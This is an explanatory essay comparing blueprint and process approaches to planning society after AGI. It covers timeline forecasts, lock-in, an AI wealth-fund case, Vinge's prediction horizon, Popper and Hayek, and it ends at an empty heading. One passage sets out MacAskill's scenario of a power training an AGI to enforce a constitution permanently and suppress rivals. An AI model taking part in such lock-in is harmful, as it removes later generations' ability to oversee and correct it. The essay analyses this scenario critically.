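# Blueprint and process approaches to planning the future after AGI

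## What planning for the world after AGI means

Planning for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) means deciding, before AGI exists, what people should aim for once it does. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Most work on AI safety concerns whether such systems will do what their makers want and whether someone will use them to cause a catastrophe. People planning for the world after AGI assume that its arrival goes tolerably well, and ask what kind of society should follow and how much of it anyone should settle now. The philosopher William MacAskill complains in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research nonprofit where he works, that companies are racing to build superintelligent AI while almost nobody has described a good outcome.

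People who try to plan for the world after AGI do so in two ways. The blueprint approach is to describe a desired end state or set of institutions and work towards it. The process approach is to plan for conditions under which people can go on deliberating and choosing, without fixing the result. Either way, planners have to deal with the claim by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge that nobody can predict what follows superintelligence.

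The dispute between the two approaches arose among transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the distant future are a moral priority. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, defends strong longtermism, the view that these effects are in many situations the most important feature of an action. MacAskill told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he feels very confident of the weaker claim that the long-term future is one priority among several.

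### The terms

Writers set different thresholds for AGI, which matters when reading forecasts. One example of AGI would be a single program that could work as a firm's tax accountant one month and its patent lawyer the next, about as well as the firm's own staff. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at roughly the median human's level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and covers ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception; OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on it. That score is now old, and Genewein and colleagues list recent feats that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In an April interview, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google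 DeepMind, still saw gaps in memory, reliable reasoning and learning from new experience, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Genewein and colleagues suggest comparing a machine with tens of thousands of experts, about as many as work in a whole research field, who cooperate on one problem for ten years. To qualify, the machine would have to do better in one year. A system that did this for malaria, and could do it for any other problem, would be a superintelligence, though physics and the limits of computation would still constrain it.

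The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future (quoted in Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). Extinction is the obvious example, but the definition also covers outcomes that people survive, such as a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

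That dictatorship would also be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill finds the word awkward because some states of affairs last even though the people in power could change them but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain after it. Under this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, and a society can keep changing in many respects after one feature is locked in.

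An end state is a condition of society meant to last, such as the ideal city in Plato's *Republic*. A caretaker government that holds office until an election is instead a stage on the way to something else. The term "end state" describes what a planner intends, whereas lock-in can happen to a society that never intended it.

### How near AGI is

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than two decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on 10 November that they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They were influenced most by an estimate from METR, an organisation that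 measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Hassabis said in October that he expects AGI in two to three years, which Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) works out as 2028 or 2029; the previous December he had said it could be five to ten years away. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a much later median date of 2050, from a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. The survey set a demanding standard for AGI, which must beat a top-tenth professional at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the fast forecasts using OpenAI's in-house data, in which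 the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply. Forecasters who expected fast progress have the better recent record, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the last eighteen months and found that superforecasters were among those who had underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. A government that legislates now should plan for the possibility that AGI arrives within its own term of office and the possibility that it takes a generation.

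### Why plan past AGI at all

One option is to wait and leave the decisions to people who live after AGI, since they will know more than anyone does today. This works only if the decisions are still theirs to make when the time comes.

In his path-dependence essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that AGI could remove the limits on how long founders can keep an institution serving their aims. History seems to favour waiting, since dynasties fall, fortunes disperse and later generations rewrite constitutions. MacAskill accepts that record, but attributes the turnover to the fact that rulers die, their successors grow up with different values, and founders can't count on institutions to keep serving their aims after they die. With AGI, a government or alliance that held decisive military power could try to make its constitution last. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and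 to have the goal of enforcing it. It would put the machines that do the work of soldiers and police under that constitution, and have them stop anyone from building rivals. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack could destroy it. As newer systems learned and changed, it would reload the original from time to time to check that they still held to the same goals. The founders' chosen interpreter would therefore remain in place, whereas a supreme court reinterprets its founding text as judges come and go.

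A government could make its hold on power permanent in stages. If it is sure of ten years in power, it can use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

Control is one decision of this kind, and the values of AI systems are another. In a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared choosing an AI's character to choosing the dispositions of the world's entire workforce, including the advisers to heads of state. He expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI systems as they come to trust them. At present, a few people at each of a handful of AI companies choose that character. An early choice could also set a precedent for how developers design superintelligence.

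The first distribution of resources could also persist indefinitely if defending resources becomes much easier than taking them from others. MacAskill's example is the settlement of other star systems, where a finders-keepers rule would favour whoever is most powerful at the time and an auction would favour whoever is richest. Choices about resources can be irreversible even without new technology. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* describes how Britain gave its oil revenue away in tax cuts, while Norway used a similar windfall to build one of the world's great public investment funds. A British government that now prefers Norway's policy cannot recover the oil that has already been extracted.

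The long-range version of the argument is shaky. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point of his case that this century matters more than any other, and calls his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", with no in-depth technical report behind it. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, which leaves most of the matter open. But Karnofsky's doubt is about societies that stay stable for billions of years. Planning makes sense even if choices made during the transition will be hard to undo for only a few decades, and the oil revenues meet that standard without any AGI.

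### Sharing the wealth: a running case

Governments have begun to face a small version of the problem. In late November 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he had told two ministries to study an AI wealth fund, which would distribute part of what the technology earns among citizens (News, *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens*, 2026). He agreed in principle with a proposal by the US senator Bernie Sanders. Cameron (2026), a critic of such funds, describes Sanders's plan in *Silicon Valley Socialism* as a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, a portfolio of about seven trillion dollars. According to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, the Malaysian government has yet to explain where the money would come from, who would qualify or when payments could start. If such a government expected AGI to bring an economy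 in which most income goes to whoever owns the machines, it would have to decide today how its citizens will share that income.

A blueprint planner decides in advance what a fair division would look like in a society with AGI, such as a public half-share in every AI company and an equal dividend for each adult, and writes it into the constitution. Citizens then know what they will get, and anyone can measure a year's policy against the plan. She also acts before private ownership becomes entrenched. But her plan depends on her forecast of the future economy. Genewein and colleagues think it highly plausible that much of the work today's AI can do will become a cheap commodity. If that holds for AGI as well, the profits might go to whoever owns the land and the power stations, and half the shares in AI companies would be worth little. The plan would then need changing, which would be hard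 because it is in the constitution.

A process planner fixes how and when people can choose the scheme, and how they can revise it. He might put the shares in a fund that no government may sell, pay a modest provisional dividend, and set a date some years after AGI for an elected assembly to choose the scheme, with a review every decade. MacAskill compares this approach to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. His own version is viatopia, an intermediate state in which society is on course for a future almost as good as any it could reach, whatever that future looks like. The process planner does not have to guess what the economy will look like, but he is still guessing that the assembly will have the power to decide when the date arrives. His plan is also not neutral, since a government that buys shares for the public has already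 taken a side on who should own what AGI produces.

A piecemeal planner works on this year's worst problem without any picture of the destination. Karl Popper called this "piecemeal engineering", and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it "protopianism". Malaysia already practises some of it. Anwar said the conditions of Google's $15 billion investment include 600 million ringgit (about $146 million) for water infrastructure in the state of Negeri Sembilan and advanced AI training for 1,000 young Malaysians. Neither measure depends on a view about AGI, and if the training turns out to be useless, the government can ask the next investor for something else. MacAskill objects, in his viatopia essay for Forethought, that the transition will bring many huge problems at once, and that a planner with no view of where society should go cannot say whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow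 it down to gain wisdom and security. The problem for the wealth fund is more specific. Ownership of the AI companies may never be the worst problem of any single year, because lost jobs or water shortages are more urgent. A piecemeal planner could therefore miss the last chance to change who owns the companies without ever having considered the issue.

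## What the prediction-horizon claim says

Both the blueprint planner and the process planner in the wealth-fund case rely on forecasts. The prediction horizon is the point, usually the arrival of superintelligence, beyond which such forecasts supposedly stop working. People who invoke it make several different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Vinge's argument

The best-known version comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called this event the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had encountered the problem first. When they tried to extrapolate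 technology honestly, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and the wall was getting closer.

His argument starts with speed. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, in which every change has to be tried out on living creatures. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials faster still, and could design its own successor, would outpace humans as humans outpaced other animals.

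Speed alone gives what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, such as a human-like mind running a million times faster than ours. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. To illustrate it, he asks whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. People facing a strongly superhuman mind would be in the dog's position. This comparison relies on the principle that a mind cannot foresee what a much greater mind will do, which Vinge never states as a premise or argues for separately. He writes that he has "only analogies to point to" for what happens in the weeks after the singularity.

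Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, a transhumanist forum. Hanson collected the results in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge remarked that most people he had talked to before doubted that machines could ever equal humans, whereas this group mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

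The word "singularity" was part of the trouble. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist writer who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had found it used in three ways. One was a transcension, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Another was an inflexion point, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down. The third was a prediction horizon, the date after which we can't predict or understand much because things have become too strange. A prediction horizon describes the observer's ignorance, and it could exist even if nothing transcendent happened. Vinge accepted the prediction horizon as part of what he had meant, but denied ever meaning that anything becomes infinite.

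The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later made a similar division, in which, according to LessWrong, Vinge represents the "event horizon" school. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky points out that the strong forms of these views contradict one another. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is denying that there is a horizon.

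When questioned, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took this to mean that Vinge did not literally believe the future after superhuman intelligence was unknowable. That reading slightly overstates Vinge's retreat, since he also wrote that his intuition still favoured the stronger view that it was, though he had no "killer argument" for it.

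Someone who cites Vinge today could mean any of these:

- The total claim: nothing anyone does now changes the odds of any later outcome.
- The detail claim: nobody can foresee particular actions and inventions, but people can foresee some outcomes.
- The values claim: nobody can foresee what people would judge good after learning more.
- The fog claim: predictions become gradually less reliable the further ahead they reach, with no sharp edge.

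### The total claim

Let V be the value of how things turn out after superintelligence, on whatever scale the planner uses, and let a be something she could do now. P(V) is the probability she gives to an outcome of that value, and P(V|a) is the probability she gives it on the assumption that she does a. The total claim is that

P(V|a) = P(V) for every present action a and every later value V.

The expected value of an action a is the sum of V × P(V|a) over all possible values V. If the equation holds, this sum is the same for every available action, so nobody would have a reason to steer the future, as Bostrom objected at the symposium.

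Ordinary unpredictability is much weaker than this. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed at the symposium that an event is predictable, to some degree, whenever we do not give all possible futures equal probability. The 1996 American presidential election was predictable in this sense because Clinton was a strong favourite over Dole. Suppose a planner thinks the future will be either good or bad and gives each a probability of 50%. By Nielsen's definition, she cannot predict which will happen. But if she believes that a treaty between the AI powers would raise the chance of the good future to 60%, and that an arms race would lower it to 40%, she still has an excellent reason to work for the treaty. People can also predict events that they cannot affect, such as sunrise.

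Prediction sometimes fails because small actions matter so much. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell on what he called singular points, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside or the spark that starts a forest fire. On a watershed between two valleys, an imperceptible deviation decides which one we descend into. A push there decides the outcome, but it changes the planner's odds only if she has some idea which valley lies on which side. The equation holds for her if she has none, but even slight evidence about the valleys makes it fail.

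Vinge took roughly Maxwell's position. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though it may be unclear which nudge is right. So his paper, which made the prediction horizon famous, does not support the total claim.

The claim is implausible anyway, because it has to hold for every action. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and a nuclear war this year would raise the chance that no civilisation exists in 2100. A defender could instead make the narrower claim that, if superintelligence arrives, nothing people did beforehand affects what follows. This would require every difference in the starting conditions to have no lasting effect, including what goals the developers gave the system, who controlled it and whether it had rivals. The analogy with animals gives no reason to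 expect that. A dog can't understand its owner's plans for the weekend, but whether it bites visitors can still affect how it spends the weekend.

### The detail claim

Someone playing against a strong chess engine cannot predict its every move, because if she could, she could play as well as it does. But she can be nearly certain that she will lose. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. The further an agent's intelligence exceeds ours, the less confident we are about its exact actions, and the more confident we can be that it will achieve its goals.

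Chess ratings put a number on that confidence. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above her opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. Nobody needs to foresee a single move to do this calculation.

The prediction works because the player knows the engine's goal, the rules limit what can happen on the board, and the engine is far stronger than she is. If two equally rated engines play each other, D is zero, the expected score is 0.5, and we can only guess which will win. If a prankster may have programmed the engine to lose, we can't predict the result from its strength until we know whether he did. The second problem is more serious for superintelligence, because its goals are what people worry about.

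At the symposium, Bostrom proposed a way to narrow down the goals, which he called the track hypothesis. A superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, which would come from its creators unless they made a serious mistake. The values that influential people are likely to hold at the time would therefore define a fairly small number of destinations, and once events were on the track to one of them, they would reach it. Bostrom granted that this might not tell us much in practice. Even if we knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, we might not be able to work out which physical arrangement of the universe would do that. The hypothesis also assumes that one set of values wins. If many agents compete, Bostrom expected economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, which is more like forecasting a market than a chess game.

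Nielsen, who approached the matter through physics, thought Vinge's position needed three separate hypotheses. The Dominant AI Hypothesis is that within a few decades AI will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is that, if this happens, we cannot make predictions beyond that point. The Defeatist Hypothesis is that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict. Nielsen considered the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic.

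Nielsen argued against defeatism by pointing out that people keep discovering what cannot be done. Physicists have strong reasons to think that faster-than-light signals, which would allow messages into the past, are impossible. In 1982 two groups proved, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have identified a problem, Succinct Circuit Value, that neither an ordinary computer nor a quantum computer can solve efficiently. A superintelligence would face all these limits. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not attainable.

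Planners need different predictions, though. A government designing a wealth fund needs to know how social, political and economic institutions will develop, and Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about that.

In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, suggested that we might predict more useful things without understanding much. He observed that insects manage to live alongside humans. A butterfly doesn't know what a person is, but it escapes some collectors by avoiding large animals. Lice and cockroaches thrive around us. Insects' built-in models of the world capture the few facts about humans that matter to them, and Finney thought we might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans. The weakness of the comparison is that insects acquired those models through natural selection, over many generations in which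 those with worse instincts died. Humanity has had no practice with superintelligence and may not get many tries.

Hanson went further and argued that humans could understand superhuman minds in general terms. Vinge had said in interviews that we would be to posthumans as goldfish are to us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have a general language and well-developed sciences of the mind, and groups of people already understand systems that no individual member could. Vinge had moved some way towards this view. He wrote that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition from the processes beneath it. We could imagine such a creature fairly well. But understanding it in general would not be enough to predict what it was about to do, just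 as a company can know how a rival works without knowing what the rival will launch next year.

### The values claim

Even a perfect forecast of events would not settle which of them to welcome. For example, the rule that a public fund pays each adult an equal dividend is clear today, but it would become unclear if a citizen could make a thousand copies of her mind, each of which remembers being her. The fund would either pay all of them, which would let people multiply their income by copying themselves, or pay only one and leave a thousand thinking beings with nothing. Even if planners knew how many copies people would make, they would still have to decide what is fair.

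Vinge raised this problem in 1993. He asked what happens when people can copy and merge pieces of the self, and concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. He thought that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds joined by narrow channels such as speech. But he expected some notions of ethics to still apply, and saw an early hint of them in a rule he attributed to the mathematician I. J. Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He also thought that much of what we value, including knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

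In his comment for the 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky responded to the same uncertainty by giving his allegiance to the superintelligence, even over humanity. He reasoned that he could not work out what was ultimately good and that a superintelligence would be better at it. He admitted that this assumes moral questions have true answers, and that without the assumption he could be "suicidally wrong". Vinge found the essay appealing and distrusted it for that reason. He noted that many successful ideologies have included the claim that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was either. Yudkowsky later abandoned the position.

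The values claim depends less on superintelligence than the others do, since people could also revise their moral views over a few centuries of ordinary learning. It applies to some judgements more than others. Few people expect to discover that killing everyone would have been fine, but many could imagine changing their minds about copied people.

### The fog claim

Hanson saw "no sharp horizon" ahead. In his view our vision of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". A simple model shows how fog can still produce something like a horizon. Suppose that a forecast starts with a small error e₀, and that the error doubles every d years. After t years it has grown to

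e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d).

If the forecast is useless once the error reaches some size E, it is good for T = d × log₂(E/e₀) years. Because of the logarithm, measuring the present a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten doublings, or about twenty years if errors double every two years. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who writes that for intelligent machines too, things become "too misty to compute" beyond some time frame, and further computing power doesn't help. In systems of this kind, a superintelligence would also have a horizon, though a more distant one than ours.

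The fog and Vinge's wall may differ mainly in speed. Hanson observed that most thoughtful people would agree that it is very hard to imagine our descendants' world a billion years from now. Vinge's radical claim was that a comparable change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. If forecasts fail in proportion to how much the world has changed, rather than how many years have passed, a very fast transition would thicken the fog so quickly that it would look like a wall.

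Hanson doubted that the transition would be that fast. He argued that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that the huge increase in computer speeds during the twentieth century had hardly affected growth. Finney answered that computers might not yet have been powerful enough to make a difference. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

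Forecasts of AI have a mixed record. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge's own forecast window has four years left, and the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 would arrive within it. Two famous forecasts are a poor sample, but the recent errors Todd found when scoring superforecasters also suggest that AI is already hard to predict over short periods.

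Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) studied much longer periods in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and up to 25 years. To give long-range forecasting a fair chance, they chose matters that rarely change, namely whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether national borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders, where specialist knowledge had given no advantage at short range. Accuracy therefore declines at different rates for different topics, and a planner can ask which of her assumptions will stay predictable for longer. But forecasters can do well on matters that rarely change by expecting little change, and that habit might fail when superintelligence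 arrives. Nothing smarter than humans appeared during those 25 years, so a study of this kind can measure how accuracy declines over time but can't show whether there is a point further on beyond which prediction is impossible.

The horizon also depends on the observer. Michael Lorrey argued on the mailing list that people whose own intelligence grew along with the technology would see further as they advanced, and so would never reach it. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would experience it as a moving horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and was not sure that anyone could go through it and remain the same person. He compared it to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, and wrote that although one could call the child an enhanced embryo, the change is too great for the image of a moving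 horizon to fit.

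## Blueprints: designing the end state in advance

A blueprint planner commits herself before the fog lifts, so it matters how much she commits herself to. Seeger (2025), in *Utopian Variations*, a study of utopian writing, defines a blueprint as a systematic, prescriptive outline of a possible way of organising society. Such outlines differ in four features, all of which come in degrees:

- Detail: how much the planner specifies, from a principle such as equality down to next year's tax rate.
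- Finality: how long she wants the arrangement to last.
- Coverage: how much of life it governs, from a single institution to work, family and religion together.
- Control: who may change it, from nobody, or a small elite, to any majority of adults.

The features vary independently. The blueprint planner's constitution for sharing AI wealth is detailed and hard to change, but it covers little of life. Karl Marx, as Popper read him, had a final goal that covered nearly all of life, with almost no detail. Marx expected history to produce the institutions of the new society and declined to design them. Popper still accused him of "utopian engineering" because, as the 1951 article *The Politics of Democracy* summarises the charge, Marx planned his means around an absolute end.

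### Plato, Wells and Max More

Plato's *Republic* is high on all four features. Socrates, the main speaker, divides the city into rulers, soldiers and producers. He denies the rulers and soldiers private property and families, and decides which musical modes the young may hear. Only the philosopher-rulers could change anything, and he would educate them to preserve the design. But he predicts that the city will decay once its rulers miscalculate the right time to breed children. Finality therefore concerns what a planner wants to last, even if she doesn't believe it will.

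H. G. Wells wrote *A Modern Utopia* (1905) against this tradition. He thought nobody could believe in a permanently perfect state after Darwin, and that a modern utopia "must be not static but kinetic", a stage leading to further stages. So his plan is low on finality, but it is detailed and covers most of life. Wells describes a world state that owns all the land, an index near Paris with a record of every human being, and a ruling order called the samurai. Any sufficiently educated adult over 25 can join by accepting a Rule that bans alcohol and tobacco and requires a week alone in the wilderness every year. The samurai run the courts and ministries. At least a tenth of the supreme legislature must come from outside the order, but only samurai can vote, so most people have no say in how their society keeps changing.

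Max More, the transhumanist who expected a "Surge", also left out the detail. He and his fellow extropians spoke of "extropia", a society that keeps improving and never settles into static perfection. Sand (2024), in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, quotes him as defining transhumanism by its values and "general direction, not specific goals". This prescribes too little to count as a blueprint, but Sand points out that it still includes the judgement that the present human condition is badly defective and that transhumanists know which way improvement lies. Someone who thinks that ageing gives life its shape disagrees about the direction, so leaving the destination open does not answer her objection.

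In *Prospects for Utopia in Space* (2016), the philosopher Christopher Yorke calls the two approaches teleological and horizonal. A teleological utopia aims at a stable ideal state, while the goal of a horizonal utopia recedes as people approach it. Yorke also describes a discursive model, in which writers use imagined societies to criticise their own. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher argues that humanity should organise itself around large utopian projects. He adopts Yorke's contrast, calling the two kinds blueprint and horizonal utopias, and favours the horizonal kind, partly because a movement without an end state cannot use one to justify violence.

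Danaher also fears that a finished society would stagnate. His example is the film *Wall-E*, in which robots on a spaceship feed and entertain passengers who no longer want to do anything else. Sand compares this with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state conditions people from birth and exiles dissenters. He finds the spaceship much less troubling, since its passengers seem to have chosen their comfort and could presumably give it up. But passengers who grew up on the ship never chose it, and may be unable to want to leave because they have known nothing else. Whether later generations can change the arrangement matters more than whether the founders agreed to it.

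A horizonal planner still needs a way to tell improvement from mere change. Danaher uses Yorke's definition of utopia, an achievable scheme of radical improvement that leaves every affected party better off while respecting everyone's rights. Sand asks why people who are already too rich should have to gain as well. The 50% public stake that Sanders wants in the AI companies would not meet Yorke's definition if it left today's shareholders poorer, so a horizonal utopian might have to reject a reform that many blueprint planners would accept.

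### Popper on utopian engineering

Popper set out the standard case against blueprints in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wrote it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, to account for totalitarianism, after fascism had taken over his native Austria. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rebuilding a whole society to one design requires strong central rule by a few people.
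2. Rulers of that kind discourage criticism, so they don't find out whom their measures are hurting.
3. The rebuilding takes longer than one ruler's lifetime. If the successors adopt a different ideal, the earlier sacrifices were for nothing.
4. No scientific method can establish which ideal is right, so people who hold rival ideals have to win each other over or crush each other.
5. The attempt is therefore likely to end in dictatorship and violence.

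In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper (1948) compares disputes over the ideal state to religious disputes, which argument often fails to settle. He also thought that a government that changes everything at once cannot learn from its mistakes, because it cannot tell which change caused which result.

Popper's alternative, piecemeal engineering, still uses blueprints. He recommends them for single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts, because a failure there does little damage and is fairly easy to repair. He therefore objects more to how much of society a blueprint covers than to how detailed it is. A precise law for a wealth fund might be good piecemeal engineering by his standard, provided a later parliament could repeal it.

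Sand doubts that anyone can draw the line where Popper wants it. Military conscription affects nearly every family and restricts a basic freedom, yet democracies introduce it as an ordinary policy. Popper admitted that small reforms can add up to a transformation, and finally said that the difference lay in "caution and preparedness for unavoidable surprises". Sand replies that caution is a luxury of stable and prosperous countries. A state under invasion may have to act drastically, and many liberal states began in revolutions and civil wars. He also cites the political theorist Barbara Goodwin, who wrote that a utopian need not be more coercive than the founders of the welfare state were.

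These replies show that piecemeal reformers coerce people too, but they don't answer the point about criticism, since a government in an emergency also needs to hear when its measures fail. A planner can answer that point only through the control feature, by letting the people who live under the plan amend it. The premise about rival ideals is weaker than Popper thought, at least in democracies. Voters disagree about the just level of taxation as deeply as they disagree about some religious questions, and the losers generally accept the result because they can try again at the next election.

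Popper treated the succession of rulers as a reason why utopian projects fail. But succession has also protected people from these projects, because a bad design rarely lasted after those who imposed it died or stopped believing in it. The constitution-enforcing AGI that MacAskill describes, which Popper could not have considered, would remove this protection. Popper's third premise would then be false, and a blueprint would be more dangerous than he claimed.

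### Knowledge that no planner has

Popper argued separately that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with knowledge that already exists. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he observed that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is sailing half-empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and goes out of date quickly, so a central planner could not collect it in time to use it. Prices let people respond to it without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. Hayek concluded that a planner who replaces prices with her own decisions will use resources less well than the people she is planning for.

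The conclusion holds against detailed plans for who produces what, but not against plans for the rules under which people trade. Hayek drew up such plans himself. In 1949 he complained that liberals lacked a utopia of their own, and thirty years later he published a model constitution in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. It included an assembly whose members would serve a single fifteen-year term, elected by people of their own age in the year they all turned 45. This is a detailed blueprint, though it covers only the making of laws.

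Even a superintelligent planner might be unable to collect the knowledge it needs, because people often discover what they want only when they see what it costs, and an economy full of AI systems would generate new local knowledge about as fast as a central system could gather it. The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought in 1967 that ordinary computers had already solved this problem, since they could solve a market's equations in less than a second, but the equations were only part of the difficulty. Even if AGI could plan an economy well, someone writing a blueprint today has to fix the details before she can use it. Hayek's argument is therefore a reason to set the dividend as a share of profits, which adjusts automatically, instead of as a sum in dollars.

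### Changing values and half-built plans

MacAskill's own objection, in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, is about values. Past utopias look bad to us now, and their mistakes seem obvious, even though the people who designed them were as confident as anyone is today. Our descendants will know more than we do, so any utopia we design would probably look abhorrent to them.

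Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which gave the genre its name, partly supports him. Its citizens keep slaves, need permission to travel, and expect wives to kneel and confess their faults to their husbands. But they also work only six hours a day and tolerate most religions. The record of utopian ideas looks worse than it is because people stop calling an idea utopian once it succeeds. Sand's example is equality before the law, which he thinks entered politics as fanciful speculation. The argument also assumes that later generations have better judgment. Plato would have found modern democracy abhorrent, and few people take that as evidence against it. MacAskill needs a reason to expect that our descendants will have learned more about ethics rather than just changed their views. If he has one, planners should expect to be wrong and make their plans easy to revise, but they can still plan.

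People also disagree about what is fair, even without uncertainty about the future. Sand retells an example by the economist Amartya Sen, in which three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each has a good claim, and Sen doubts that any theory of justice could rank the claims without being somewhat arbitrary. An AI dividend raises the same dispute among citizens who need the money, people who would use it well, and the engineers and investors who built the systems. A blueprint has to choose a principle for dividing the money, so some people with reasonable claims will lose out.

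A plan can be right in every part and still do harm if people carry out only some of it. Economists call this the problem of the second best, and the philosopher David Estlund applies it to theories of justice. Sand explains it with a cake: someone without flour, eggs or butter can't make most of a cake by mixing the other ingredients. Suppose a government plans to let AI replace most workers and to share the profits through a public fund. If it allows the automation but never sets up the fund, it leaves most people poorer than if it had done nothing. A blueprint planner therefore has to say what order the parts should come in and which are worth having alone.

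### What blueprints are good for

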